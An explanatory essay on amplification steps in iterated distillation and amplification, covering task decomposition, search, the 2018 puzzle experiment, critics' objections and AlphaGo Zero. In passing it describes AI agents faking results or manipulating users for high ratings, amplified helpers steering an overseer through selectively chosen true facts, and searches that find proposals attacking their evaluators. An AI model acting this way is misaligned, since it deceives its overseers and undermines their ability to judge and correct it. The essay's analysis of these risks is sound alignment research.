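# Ways to amplify an AI agent besides task decomposition, and whether any of them is safe

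## What an amplification step is, and what would make one safe

Iterated distillation and amplification (IDA) is a scheme for training AI systems to do work that people can neither demonstrate nor reliably judge. It alternates between two steps. An amplification step turns an agent into a more capable system that is slower and takes more resources to run. A distillation step then trains a fast new agent to reproduce what that system does, and the cycle repeats with the new agent. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, developed the scheme from about 2016 onwards, working at OpenAI for part of that time.

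The hope behind IDA is that a weak but trustworthy agent can become very capable and stay trustworthy. Much of the writing about it assumes that the amplification step is task decomposition, which means splitting a task into subtasks, giving each to a copy of the agent and combining the answers. But IDA leaves the choice of step open, and there are many other ways to make an agent more capable. It can search through many possible outputs for the one with the best score, think for longer, or look things up. People can also have copies of it debate in front of a judge, or have it design its own successor. Much of IDA's value may depend on whether any of these could safely fill the role that its supporters intend for decomposition.

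### The training loop

Suppose a developer wants an AI personal assistant that is better than any human one. The cautious approach is imitation, where the developer collects records of a good human assistant, H, at work and trains the AI to do what H would have done. Imitation keeps the AI within the range of known human behaviour, which reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it. Staying within that range also keeps the AI at about the human level, since even a perfect imitation of H would make the same choices as H, including when H had no idea what to do.

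The bolder way is reinforcement learning, in which the developer scores the results and the AI learns to do whatever raises the score. It may find strategies that no human would have thought of. But somebody has to supply the score. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes some tasks as "beyond human scale", among them economic policy, scientific research and the security of a large computer network. A single person can't do these tasks or take in enough information to judge someone else's attempt. Waiting for the outcome, such as several years of economic growth, gives feedback far too slowly to learn from. So developers tend to use a proxy they can measure, such as users' reported satisfaction. An agent that optimizes hard enough for that proxy may learn to fake good results or manipulate users into giving it high ratings.

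In IDA, the developer starts with the cautious method and tries to build more capable agents from there. The first agent, A[0], learns to imitate H. It has no skill that H lacks, but it runs much faster, and the developer can run as many copies of it as the budget allows. H can therefore delegate tasks to the copies. One copy looks for a slot for the client's weekly team meeting, another works out what to order for the client's lunch, another balances the client's personal budget, and H puts the results together. Amplify(H, A[0]) denotes this whole arrangement of H, the copies and any aids such as an external memory. It is slow and costly, but it makes much better decisions than H could make alone.

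Now the developer trains a second agent, A[1], to produce quickly what Amplify(H, A[0]) produces slowly. H then gets a staff of A[1]s, and that larger system serves as the teacher of A[2]. In general:

A[n+1] = Distill(Amplify(H, A[n]))

In their experiments, Christiano and colleagues distilled the amplified system by supervised learning, training the new agent to predict the system's answers. They suggested that later work might instead derive a reward from the amplified system and train the agent to maximise it. With either method, the agent learns to produce the results but need not learn the procedure behind them, so it may solve the task in a completely different way from the amplified system.

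Distillation usually loses some ability, too. In *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda*, Chi Nguyen (2020) describes an agent that starts at ability level X. Amplification raises it to X + a, and distillation then lowers it to X + a − d, so a round is worth running only if a is larger than d.

### What "aligned" means here

In this literature, "aligned" has a narrow sense. An agent is aligned if it is trying to do what its user wants. Nguyen gives the example of an AI whose user wants a wall painted blue. If the AI is aligned, it aims to paint the wall whatever colour the user wants, and blue matters to it only because the user wants it. It may guess the colour wrong or paint badly and still be aligned.

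So an aligned system can do a lot of damage through incompetence. Christiano, who reviewed and commented on the first third to half of Nguyen's text, wrote that IDA aims to rule out catastrophic actions that the AI intends. He described avoiding catastrophic mistakes as a further problem, whose solution depends partly on where people choose to use the system, as it would with a well-meaning human assistant.

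A related property is corrigibility. A corrigible agent keeps its users informed, in control and able to correct it. An agent that temporarily took power away from its user to better serve the user's long-term values could arguably be called aligned, but it wouldn't be corrigible. IDA's supporters mostly aim for corrigibility, partly because it seems easier to achieve. An AI doesn't need a deep theory of human values to work out that people object to an assistant that lies to them or ignores them. It is less clear exactly how corrigibility and alignment are related. Nguyen attributed to Christiano the view that a corrigible agent is always aligned, and Christiano replied that he didn't really think so, though he might well have said it.

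A step is alignment-preserving if its output is aligned whenever its input is. The safety argument for IDA starts with A[0], which is aligned, or nearly so, because it imitates a person who is trying to help. If amplification and distillation both preserve alignment, then A[1] is aligned, therefore A[2] is, and so on.

The argument is inductive, and a small loss of safety at each step can add up. CeSIA's *Iterated Amplification*, part of an online textbook on AI safety, gives a simple calculation. Suppose that a model misbehaves 1% of the time and that a larger system combines ten of its decisions, any one of which can ruin the result. If the failures are independent, the larger system fails with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. It may be much more capable than the single model and still fail nearly ten times as often. Any step that calls the agent many times has some version of this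 problem, whether or not it splits the task.

### What counts as amplification

In 2016 Christiano posed the search for a good amplification step as a problem in its own right, which he called capability amplification. The problem is to use a policy A, which maps what an agent observes to what it does, to implement a better policy, A⁺.

Whoever implements A⁺ may run any number of agents that use A, let them talk to each other, use any other available tool and do some of the thinking themselves. The only real constraint is a time limit. In Christiano's example, A gets one second and A⁺ gets one day, which is 86,400 times as long. This problem might be easier than building a good AI from scratch, because the starting point is already almost as good as the target and the implementation can be very inefficient. The process can even start with the empty policy, which never does anything. A⁺ is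 then whatever people can do by themselves in a day.

Christiano defines "better" by preference. He writes A ⪰ B if people would be at least as happy with A as with B in any situation that they think might arise in practice. A more capable policy that works against its users therefore ranks below a less capable one that helps them. This makes the name "capability amplification" a little misleading, since the definition already includes a concern for safety. If two policies each do better in some situations, neither ranks above the other, unless we settle for comparing them on average.

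In his example, A is asked whether table salt or table sugar is more soluble in water, and it answers that it doesn't know. But a person with twenty seconds and access to A can first ask how to measure solubility, and A replies that one sees how much of the substance dissolves in a fixed quantity of water. The person then asks how much of each dissolves in a litre, and A answers 360 grams for salt and 2 kilograms for sugar. The person can now answer that sugar is about six times more soluble than salt. A had all the relevant facts from the beginning but hadn't connected them with the question.

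The previous example was decomposition on a very small scale. A could also answer the same question by reading two rows of a reference table that lists the solubility of common substances. This step uses only one copy of A and doesn't split the question into parts. The table helps A because it contains chemists' measurements, and A need not have known either figure beforehand.

Or suppose that A gets no table and no helpers, only more time. It makes notes to itself before answering. It recalls that a cook can stir two kilograms of sugar into a litre of water and eventually get a clear syrup, whereas far less salt will leave grains at the bottom of the pan. It concludes that sugar is more soluble, although it isn't sure by how much. The gain comes from A's own memory, which A didn't draw on when it answered quickly.

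All of these are amplification in Christiano's sense, because in each case A⁺ gives a better answer than A did. But if the substance were a new compound that nobody had measured, the table would have no row for it, while subquestions and longer thought might still produce a sensible estimate. The methods also fail in different ways. A misprint in the table leads to a confidently wrong answer however honest A is, and a long chain of notes can build on a bad first guess and end up further from the right answer.

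### An open choice

The first sketch of IDA was a template with two slots, Amplify and Distill, and it did not fully specify what should go in either. Christiano and colleagues list the construction of Amplify as one of three design decisions, along with the choice of training tasks and the method of distillation, and they say that they focus on delegation "in this article". A year earlier, *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (Christiano, 2017) had described two versions of the amplification step, one in which the agent breaks a question into pieces and another in which it thinks longer about an issue by repeatedly updating a "cognitive workspace". The same essay treats AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself to play Go, as an example of the general pattern, with a search through possible moves as its amplification step.

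CeSIA also counts pooling the judgments of several experts as amplification, along with giving a medical researcher an AI assistant that reads the literature and highlights possible treatments. It says decomposition is common but "not necessary for amplification". A step may even use no copies of the agent and just give it more and more facts, which looks nothing like the branching tree of helpers that people usually draw to explain IDA.

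How broadly to use the word "amplification" is a matter of taste. Nguyen counts both gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting a neural network's weights, and circulating a draft for comments and revising it. Christiano replied that he hadn't meant to define anything so general that it applied outside machine learning. In principle, amplification need not involve decomposition, but he has said that the main candidates do, and that there are many varieties of decomposition.

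### How far repetition can go

A step that works once may not work a second time. Once distillation has succeeded, the agent knows the solubility table by heart, so giving it the same table again improves nothing.

Most cases are less abrupt, and Nguyen's arithmetic shows the pattern. In an invented example, an agent starts at level 10, amplification adds 8 points in the first round, 4 in the next, then 2, then 1, and each distillation loses 1 point. The agent goes from 10 to 17, then to 20, then to 21, and the fourth round leaves it at 21. Every round after that would make it worse. A step's ceiling is the highest level an agent can reach by repeating the step, which here is 21. Even with perfect distillation, the agent could never get past 26, because the gains halve each round. An agent can keep improving indefinitely only if the step's gains don't fade away as the agent improves.

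Christiano's definitions of 2016 make the idea precise without pretending that ability is a single number. Let 𝒜 be the class of policies that developers can run efficiently, for example those that fit into a ten-layer neural network. A policy C is *reachable* from A if A⁺ ⪰ C, or if there is a chain of policies in 𝒜,

A = B₀, B₁, B₂, …, Bₖ = C, with Bᵢ⁺ ⪰ Bᵢ₊₁ at every link.

In other words, amplifying any policy in the chain gives something at least as good as the next one. Every policy in the chain must belong to 𝒜. This condition plays the role of distillation, because after each compute-heavy amplification one has to return to a policy that takes little compute to run. Ideally, every policy in 𝒜 would be reachable from the empty policy.

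An *obstruction* is a division of 𝒜 into a low part 𝓛 and a high part 𝓗 such that no policy in 𝓛, after amplification, is at least as good as any policy in 𝓗. An agent that starts in 𝓛 stays there, however many rounds of amplification its developers run. Christiano suggested that researchers look both for steps that reach more policies and for obstructions that the current steps cannot overcome, until the two searches meet.

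He gave an artificial example of an obstruction, but the reasoning carries over to less artificial ones. Suppose that one person's brain stores a random function, which assigns a 0 or a 1 to every possible string of bits. The only way to find out the value for a given string is to read it to the person, one bit per second, and hear the answer. Amplification has a time limit of N seconds, so N is 86,400 if the limit is one day.

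Let 𝓛 be the set of policies that one could implement with access to the function on strings of up to N bits. When a policy in 𝓛 is amplified, the person taking part can read out at most N bits in N seconds, so they contribute only the function's values on strings of that length or shorter. The agents in the process know nothing about longer strings either, since their own policies come from 𝓛. The amplified policy is therefore still in 𝓛. With a limit of one day (N = 86,400), a string of 86,401 bits stays out of reach however many rounds of amplification are run. Cutting the string in half doesn't help, because the function is random and its values on the halves carry no information about its value on the whole. A limit of two days would only raise the maximum length to 172,800 bits.

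Whether an obstruction like this matters depends on what the inaccessible information is about. If it is noise, other random bits would do just as well. If it concerns the fine detail of the person's values, Christiano thought the loss bearable. An agent can know very little about human values and still understand that people want nothing terrible to happen, want to stay in control and don't want to fall behind their competitors, and it can learn the rest later. The loss is worse if the information is about how to act effectively, such as how to make accurate predictions, because an agent without it may lose out to a rival that has it and might not be aligned.

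### What a good step would have to do

For IDA to produce very capable and safe systems, its amplification step has to preserve alignment and have a high ceiling, or ideally no ceiling. It is easy to get one of these properties without the other. Giving an agent an accurate solubility table is about as harmless as amplification gets, but it only helps with basic chemistry. By contrast, Christiano (2017) observed that the kind of search used in AlphaGo Zero would not preserve alignment if one used it to achieve a simple goal in the real world. He thought that longer thinking might preserve alignment if the policy started out close enough to aligned.

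Christiano wants aligned systems to be competitive, meaning about as capable and cheap as the best systems built without regard to safety, because otherwise there will be pressure to use the unsafe ones. Nguyen reports Christiano's estimate that a safe system would need to be roughly 90% as efficient as its unsafe alternatives. By this standard, the level of capability a safe system needs rises whenever the competition improves.

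Nguyen acknowledges that more compute together with task decomposition is just one of many ways to amplify an agent, but also makes the disputed claim that it is the only one so far proposed as a safe step with no upper bound on capability, or a very high one. The case for it rests on HCH ("humans consulting HCH"), an idealised and unlimited tree of people who pass subquestions to one another. Nguyen therefore treats IDA as tied to decomposition, though in principle it is not. Nguyen adds that IDA's value is unclear unless researchers find another promising step.

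The claim has some caveats. Nguyen wrote the text in the summer of 2019, after about four weeks on the subject and with no earlier background in AI safety, and published it a year later without accounting for anything that had appeared since September 2019. Nguyen warns that the text errs on the side of confidence. Read strictly, the claim is also about what people had proposed by then, which leaves open what would work. Christiano's remark about longer thinking, already two years old at the time, is also slightly at odds with the word "only".

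Testing the claim requires taking the other steps one at a time and asking the same four questions about each. Where does the gain come from? It might be extra compute, outside information, or something the agent already knew but failed to use. What is the ceiling once the easy gains are gone? What preserves alignment, and does it still do so when the agent is much stronger than the people who check it? What evidence is there from things that someone has built and measured? For the solubility table, the gain comes from the chemists, the ceiling is the last row, the figures don't affect what the agent is trying to do, and anyone with a kitchen scale and a jug of water can check the result.

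## Splitting a task among many copies of the agent

Task decomposition is the amplification step that IDA's supporters have worked out in most detail. Its gain comes from using extra compute to run many copies of the agent. Ought, a non-profit, studied the idea under the name "factored cognition". Its paper *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* describes an algorithm f(x, n) that takes a task x and produces a solution while calling on a human worker at most n times. The worker has 15 minutes for each call, so with n = 1 the solution is whatever one person can manage in that time. Decomposition works if the solutions keep getting better as n grows, and it is safe if the process introduces nothing besides that improvement.

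### From one hint to a shared memory

Suppose the task is to check whether two witnesses contradict each other anywhere in a 900-page trial transcript, and A can take in only three pages at a time. Christiano's *Capability amplification* (2016, reposted in 2019) builds up in four stages to a scheme for such tasks.

In the simplest version, one copy of A looks at the task and writes a hint for another copy, which then does the task. For the transcript, the hint might be to compare the times of day that the witnesses give. The two copies together have twice as long to think as A alone. Christiano claims only that it shouldn't be hard to write a hint that is better than nothing, though the hint may not be very good.

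He then puts one copy in charge. This leader can create new copies of A, ask them questions and answer once it has heard enough. It might ask one helper when the first witness left the bar, and another when the second witness claims to have seen him there. The hint was the special case with one helper and one question.

But the leader still has to do all the splitting, and each helper has to handle alone whatever it receives. So Christiano next allows every agent to create its own helpers and to include pointers to other agents in its messages. If 300 agents each hold three pages of the 900-page transcript, an agent can pass on the whole transcript by pointing to an agent that knows who holds which pages, so no agent needs to read it all.

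Finally, he adds a large shared memory and lets the agents run programs on it. An agent could have a program find every page that contains the word "midnight". The leader can submit a program's output as the final answer without seeing it.

Christiano later made this last scheme more precise and called it meta-execution. Everything in it is a message of text and pointers. A fresh copy of A receives the question "what should be done?" and sees only the top message of a possibly enormous tree. It can open another message, create an agent, ask an agent something, or reply and stop. No agent can overwrite a message, so none has to guess which others are relying on it. Each agent has a budget of operations and must give up part of it whenever it asks for help, which keeps the tree finite.

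### What repetition leads to

Let H be a person with one day to work and any tools other than A. Amplifying the empty policy, ∅, gives H working alone. Amplifying again gives H with a staff of helpers who each do what H would do alone. If each person may ask ten questions, this second system involves 11 people, the third involves 111 and the sixth involves 111,111. The systems soon become impractically large, but their descriptions stay short because each is a simple arrangement of copies of H.

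Christiano argued that, under some fairly mild assumptions, the sequence settles at a fixed point, Ω, that further amplification doesn't change. He called Ω "very similar to HCH", the unlimited tree of people. HCH's name refers to itself because everyone in the tree has help from people who also have such help.

Nguyen illustrates HCH with a woman called Rosa, who faces a task too large for her memory and her lifespan. She gives parts of it to copies of herself, and each copy can call on further copies if its part is still too hard. The copies at the bottom get questions they can answer directly, and the copies above them combine the answers and pass the results up. The process ends when more copies would no longer change the answer. By then, success depends on whether Rosa's way of dividing up problems could solve the task in principle, and hardly at all on how much she could do by herself.

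Nobody could run this tree, but it gives researchers something definite to study. Any task beyond Ω is also beyond the amplification scheme, however many rounds the developers run. Researchers can look for such a task by thinking about people rather than machines. If no arrangement of one-day workers could do the task, no scheme built from them will do it either.

IDA is meant to approximate the tree without building it. In the 2018 experiments of Christiano and colleagues, each round carried out only one level of decomposition, and the trained agent replaced all the levels below. Because the trained agent doesn't have to copy the procedure, it can avoid the waste of solving the pieces separately.

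The teams can be badly run, because if ten copies working together do just 10% better than one copy, that is enough to train on. The copies can also work one after another on jobs where each has to wait for the previous one to finish, which would frustrate a human team. Christiano and colleagues add that the copies are all trained only to solve the problem in front of them, so there are no office politics.

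### The case for it

The safety argument is that HCH starts with human reasoning, so people can understand each way of breaking down a task and would approve of it. Christiano and colleagues give the example of choosing between two designs for a public transit system. H might ask which groups of users each design would serve badly, how often the lines would break down and what construction would cost. H then has to decide how many minutes of delay are worth a cheaper ticket, or how much an ugly viaduct matters. The agent learns these value judgments, along with the facts, from how H combines the answers. No one writes down a formula for a good transit system that the agent could learn to exploit.

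Decomposition could also shield the agents from dangerous inputs. Nguyen gives the example of a system with internet access that has to explain why the Roman Empire was so successful. Something online might reliably make the system turn against its users, and having several copies check the work wouldn't help if they all reacted the same way. But if each copy sees only a small question and a short passage, none is likely to see the full harmful input. This protection, called security amplification, depends on the hope that such inputs are rare and complicated.

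The argument for a high ceiling is that some people, including Rosa, are above a threshold of generality and could in principle learn whatever a problem requires, given enough time. Rosa may be slow, but a slow computer with enough memory can run any program that a fast one can. If her work can be divided among copies, then enough copies can do what a very long-lived Rosa could.

The comparison with computers is less reassuring than it sounds. A large enough group of people passing notes can carry out any program, since each person only has to follow simple instructions. So the group could run a program that does the work of a brilliant scientist, if it had one. The hard part is finding that program by small steps that people understand, and knowing what it will do before they run it.

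Christiano agreed that amplification can't beat letting a person think for arbitrarily long. His reply appears in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), alongside the objections of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and one of IDA's best-known critics. Christiano thought this limit harmless because he expected that people would eventually reach good enough answers to the questions we face, even if each person had only a short time.

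### The 2018 experiment

Christiano and colleagues tested whether the training loop works when the agent learns only from decomposition. They chose five puzzles that a computer can solve exactly, so they could check the results, but withheld the solutions from the agent.

One of the puzzles can be pictured as a deck of 64 cards and a machine that shuffles it the same way every time. The agent is told where one shuffle sends each card and must work out where a given card ends up after, for example, 32 shuffles. H first asks where the card is after 16 shuffles, then where a card starting from that position ends up after 16 more. If H kept splitting the questions down to single shuffles, it would need 32 look-ups, as many as following the card one shuffle at a time. Training reduces the work, because once the agent has learned to answer questions about 16 shuffles directly, H needs only two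 questions to find the answer for 32, and the agent can then learn to answer questions about 32 shuffles directly too.

| Puzzle | Question | How H splits it (simplified) | Times the training consulted H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does an item end up after k shuffles? | Do half the shuffles, then the other half | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | What is x, if x is defined from y and z? | Find y, find z, look up the result | 6,000 |
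| Wildcard search | What do the values of all strings matching a pattern add up to? | Put 0 in the first blank, then 1, and add the two sums | 10,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to this point's group? | Find a point on the way to the label, then ask from there | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How far is it from s to t? | Find the first stop on the route, then ask from there | 24,000 |

H was a short hand-written program. To avoid calling it constantly, the researchers trained a second model, H′, to predict which subquestions H would ask and how it would combine the answers. H′ and copies of the agent then produced answers together, and the agent learned to predict those answers. At first, the agent's replies were random, so it could only learn to answer questions that H could answer without help. H could then use the agent's answers to those questions to answer harder ones. The researchers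 started with puzzles of 8 elements and worked towards 64, raising the difficulty whenever the agent could predict at least 85% of its training answers.

The amplified agents learned all five puzzles almost as quickly as the same kind of model trained by ordinary supervised learning on the correct answers, with at worst a modest slowdown. Supervised learning used tens of millions of correct examples, far too many to collect from a human expert. Amplification needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to H, because learning how to split a question is much simpler than learning to answer it.

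Amplification took about twice as much computation per question. Producing one answer required between 3 and 10 calls to both the agent and H′, and the agent trained on each answer about ten times, so producing the answers took roughly as much computation as training on them. The researchers produced the answers on a separate machine while the training ran, so the whole process took no longer. Doubling the computation is far less demanding than computing the full tree, which takes an exponential amount.

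The experiment supports the claim that the loop can be stable and run on a practical amount of compute. But it provides little evidence for the two assumptions IDA makes about people. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), which announced the work, illustrates these assumptions with the example of defending a computer network. People must be able to break the job into clear parts, such as attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and ways these might combine. They must also be able to do the smallest jobs themselves, such as judging whether one line in a log file looks suspicious. In the experiment, a program did both, and no human took part.

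Christiano and colleagues said their results don't show whether people can decompose interesting real-world tasks. They also left it to whoever designs a realistic system to work out which subquestions the agent should practise on. It has to practise on every kind that could come up on the way to an answer, and these were easy to list in advance for the puzzles but wouldn't be for economic policy. The experiment also couldn't test whether decomposition preserves alignment, because a program that splits up card shuffles has no intentions towards its users and a wrong answer couldn't harm anyone.

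### The textbook that nobody understands

Christiano himself proposed one of the best tests of how much splitting a task can achieve. In his example, a system of workers who each work for only one day, and have never seen calculus, must write a very good textbook on general relativity. It may be impossible to teach one person the whole subject in a day. If so, the textbook would have to come from a group in which nobody understands the subject. The understanding would be spread over a vast number of people, who would somehow have to cooperate on individual sentences that explain the theory correctly. He called this "a hard problem" and did not take it further.

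Giving the workers an existing textbook doesn't help, because the point is to find out whether the system could reach such knowledge itself. Adding more workers doesn't obviously help either, because even if they can look up definitions for each other, someone still has to decide that curved space is worth thinking about.

Yudkowsky raised a similar challenge with an example from machine learning. In his example, the workers know only arithmetic, and a bright one can get as far as algebra by the end of the day. He asked how they could ever invent Hessian-free optimisation, a way of training neural networks that depends on second derivatives. An everyday comparison, such as acceleration in a car, can give someone a rough idea of a second derivative. But Yudkowsky knew of no comparison that would let a person without calculus use Hessian-free optimisation in an engineering design, let alone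 invent it.

In the discussion below the essay, Christiano answered that this kind of knowledge can be spread across people as long as somebody can write it down formally. One person can be responsible for a constraint {A} and another for a constraint {B}, while a third works with "the theory that satisfies both". Experts use intuition to reach quickly what the formal steps would reach slowly, but amplification can tolerate slowness. This answer works well for checking a theorem but less well for choosing which theorem to look for, since the formal rules allow endless steps that lead nowhere.

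How much this matters may depend on how long each worker has. Christiano asked a sceptical commenter whether 100,000 scientists working one after another for a week each would really fail to match one scientist working for a year. The commenter conceded that they could probably do it. A week is long enough to read a good summary of the others' findings and add something. But the commenter doubted that ten million scientists with ten minutes each could replace one scientist with a week. Ten minutes is too short to catch up, so none of them would ever hold the knowledge themselves. They would be "human transistors", switching signals without being able to see what the work was for.

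If the commenter is right, how long each worker's shift lasts matters more than how many workers there are. But as Yudkowsky understood the plan, each simulated person would work for only a day, because it would be impossible to collect enough training examples from people who each worked for a month.

At the time, Christiano thought there was a good chance people could learn to break even the invention of Hessian-free optimisation into tiny pieces without acting like transistors. He hoped for good demonstrations within a year or two. When a reader asked about them two years later, he said there had been reasonable progress on some easier physics questions, but much slower progress than he had hoped.

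### Good people in a bad machine

Suppose a thousand kind and honest clerks spend their days multiplying pairs of numbers. Together they may be calculating where a missile will land, but no clerk could tell that from their own figures. Giving each clerk the authority to refuse would make no difference, because none of them would know when to use it.

Yudkowsky's main objection compares decomposition with the Chinese room, a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle in which a person who speaks only English follows written rules for handling Chinese symbols. Searle concluded that the system doesn't understand Chinese, since the person in it doesn't. Yudkowsky thinks that a whole can have properties its parts lack, and can lack properties they have. The room could converse fluently and order dinner in Chinese without the person inside having any control over what it ordered. In the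 same way, a worker's good intentions can guide only what the worker understands. If the system understands something that no worker does, the workers' goodness doesn't automatically carry over to the system.

Christiano agreed that aligned parts don't guarantee an aligned whole, but said his argument had never relied on such a guarantee. He replied that systems become misaligned because something in them is optimising for the wrong thing. His plan is to start with weak agents that do no harmful optimisation, combine them in a way that adds capability without introducing harmful optimisation, and repeat. On this view, the clerks are dangerous only if somebody has built a search for targets into their instructions.

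So Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about whether the workers can become much more capable without such a search. Yudkowsky suspects they can't. He imagines a tree so large that the workers are in effect running a powerful search for whatever earns their approval. He expects that search to find ways of manipulating them, since people "are not secure systems". Christiano accepted that aligned workers could carry out misaligned optimisation, and that this would leave the original problem unsolved. But he thought the answer depended on how much thinking can be split into harmless pieces, which he hoped to settle by experiment.

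One commenter on the exchange observed that companies do things no employee could do alone and usually go only moderately wrong, perhaps because the executives have a rough view of the whole. Splitting a task under a leader who has such a view might therefore be safer than a split in which no copy sees beyond its own piece. However, a chief executive has years to get to know the business, and the managers below aren't vastly more intelligent than the chief executive, whereas the helpers in later rounds of IDA may well be vastly more intelligent than their leader.

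*Problems with Amplification/Distillation* (2018) discusses this situation. By the later rounds, H is like a king who relies on brilliant ministers. H can't read everything, so the helpers must summarise the evidence and predict what each policy would do. They can control the outcome without lying, because a careful choice of true facts can push a person towards almost any decision. H may accidentally train them to do this. If H asks several copies for a plan and stops as soon as one of them offers something appealing, the next agent learns to produce appealing plans quickly, and after a few rounds H's helpers could all be expert at selling their plans.

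The same essay argues that a helper often can't tell whether its own small task is harmless without the context of the whole job, which decomposition was supposed to make unnecessary. For example, whether an agent driving someone to an important meeting should brake for a pigeon depends on whether the pigeon is one of thousands in the city or the last male of its species. In a more serious case, seizing someone by force is wrong if it's a kidnapping, but may not be if the person is an escaped prisoner.

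A commenter replied that the essay had overlooked corrigibility. The agents only have to stay corrigible, not work out the right trade-off for every pigeon, and learning corrigibility may tolerate more errors than learning human values. This reply addresses the pigeon example better than the ministers example, because an agent that can't tell when it is manipulating its user can't reliably stop, even if it tries.

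The parts also may not act like good people, since in practice they are models trained to imitate people. Yudkowsky found this the most interesting part of the proposal, because a perfect imitation of a decent person would be exactly as trustworthy as that person. But imitating someone perfectly can be harder than outperforming them. For example, it is easier to build a Go program that beats a great master than one whose games scholars would mistake for his. A model that only seems human to human judges could have any trait that those judges can't detect.

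Christiano agreed, and said he wasn't counting on perfect imitation. He wanted a stronger, amplified system to inspect each new agent during training, including its internal reasoning, and to look for situations in which it would behave badly. Decomposition has to produce this stronger system, so if it doesn't add enough capability, it doesn't provide the safety check either. He said he would be largely convinced his approach was doomed if someone persuaded him that either part of this plan was impossible.

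### Knowledge that comes only in one piece

A fluent translator can read a sentence and immediately write it in another language. If several people each see only one word of the sentence and must agree on a translation by answering short questions, much of that skill disappears, because the translator learned it from whole sentences and can use it only on them.

Christiano credited Wei Dai, a frequent contributor to these discussions, with pointing out the general problem. A person may have learned to do something so well that the method is stored in the connections of their brain and can be accessed only by giving that brain the kind of input it learned from, so no sequence of small questions will extract it. The random function in the discussion of obstructions presents the same problem, but here the missing information is a skill people care about.

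Christiano replied that amplification doesn't have to preserve what people happen to know about the world. A person who never learned French can still work out a sensible way to learn it from books and conversations, and the system could do the same if it had access to them. He would worry about a skill that people need to learn anything and that they couldn't rebuild from simpler steps.

Corrigibility might be such a skill. When an assistant hears "get rid of the old files", they draw on years of experience to guess which files their boss means, whether the boss has forgotten about the tax records, and when to check before deleting anything. They probably couldn't write down how they do this. If the system splits the request into pieces too small to do harm, the helpers may also lose the understanding that made them helpful, and so take instructions too literally and miss that a request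 has two meanings.

The system could try to relearn this understanding from outside, by reading and by asking people. But the helpers it would use are already too literal, and each question it asks a person could be too small to convey the point or large enough to mislead them. It isn't clear how small the pieces must be to be safe or how large they must be to be useful, and there may be no size that is both. Narrow questions also make the transcript puzzle harder than it first looked, because a contradiction between witnesses can lie in their tone or in something neither of them mentions.

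### Work that won't divide

Many problems can't be divided neatly. People can share some of the work, but they need to know so much about each other's results that they spend most of their time catching up. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay described a scientist who takes a week to absorb everything done so far and then has to leave, and whose replacement takes a week to do the same. Rohin Shah, who summarised the debate in his alignment research newsletter, had a "weak intuition" that many important tasks are hard to decompose. He was optimistic that experiments would settle the question.

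Splitting a task among copies of an agent works well when the parts are independent, but it can fail when a discovery in one part matters to the others. In Go, for example, the agent can give each possible move to a different copy, which gives each possible reply to another copy, and so on down the tree. A player who discovers in one line that a group of stones is weak will look at every other line differently, but the copies working on those other lines won't know about the discovery unless someone tells them.

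Christiano thought the system could get around this by repeating work. If one branch needs to know what another has found, its helper can have the entire other branch worked out again. Nobody would organise a human company this way, but in IDA the trained agent answers for the entire branch at once, so the repetition takes little extra computation. This works only if the agent has learned that branch well and someone knows to ask about it. In unfamiliar research, people often don't know which distant result matters until they come across it by chance.

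The hardest work to divide is sudden insight, when a person sees a solution and can't say how they got there. Christiano suggested that a system could replace insight with a search in which the copies generate and evaluate huge numbers of proposals. This introduces the kind of powerful optimisation he had hoped to avoid, and he pointed out that the search might find a proposal that attacks the evaluators instead of solving the problem. The safety of decomposition would then be limited by how well the evaluators can recognise a good answer when the search has tried millions of proposals to find one they rate highly.

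## Searching for the output with the highest score

Search alone can amplify an agent. The agent proposes many possible outputs, a rule or a model scores them, and the amplified agent returns the one with the highest score. Nobody has to divide the task or understand how the agent produced that output. AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that Christiano treated as an example of the same loop as IDA, works this way.

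### How AlphaGo Zero learns from its own search

Earlier versions of AlphaGo first learned from thousands of human games. AlphaGo Zero skipped this stage and began with completely random play against itself (DeepMind, 2017). Its single neural network takes a board position and produces two outputs. The move prior, p, gives each move a probability and predicts which move the program will eventually play. The value, v, is a number that predicts who will win.

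Before each move, the program runs 1,600 steps of Monte Carlo tree search, which takes about 0.4 seconds, rather than playing directly from p. Each step follows one line of play forward from the current position, and at each turn it takes the move with the highest total of two quantities. One is the average value of the positions already reached through that move. The other is a bonus proportional to p/(1 + N), where N is the number of times the search has tried the move. The search therefore tries moves with a high p early on, but the bonus shrinks with every visit, so a move must keep leading to good positions for the search to keep choosing it. When the line reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the search updates the averages of all the moves that led there.

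Suppose p gives 40% to a solid defensive move and only 5% to a sacrifice. The search looks at the defence first, but in line after line the opponent has a strong reply, and the average falls. The sacrifice does better each time the search returns to it. By the end it has 1,100 of the 1,600 visits, or 69%, so the program will probably play it. Training then moves p for the sacrifice from 5% towards 69%, so that the network will suggest it sooner next time. Training also moves v towards the result of the game, z, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Both adjustments come from minimising one formula:

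l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

Here π is the list of probabilities that the search assigns to the moves, and the last term keeps the network's weights, θ, small to prevent overfitting.

Training p to predict the search's choice is the distillation step. A better p makes the next search stronger, which gives p a better target. According to *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, this loop also converges towards a fixed point.

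*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) measured how much the search adds on the Elo scale, where a player rated 200 points higher wins about 75% of the time. After 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185 with five seconds of search per move. The same network was rated 3,055 when it played the move with the highest p. By the standard Elo formula, this 2,130-point gap means the network alone would win about one game in 210,000 against the version with search. Without search, the network was slightly weaker than the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015, and one amplification step made it the strongest player in the tournament.

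The gap also shows how much distillation loses. After 40 days of learning to predict the search's choices, the network was still more than 2,000 points behind. This didn't stop progress, because each new search started from a better network.

*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017) describes nearly the same method under the name "expert iteration" and applies it to the board game Hex. A slow tree search is the expert, and a fast neural network is the apprentice that learns to imitate it. The apprentice then helps the expert by suggesting where to search, estimating the value of positions, or both.

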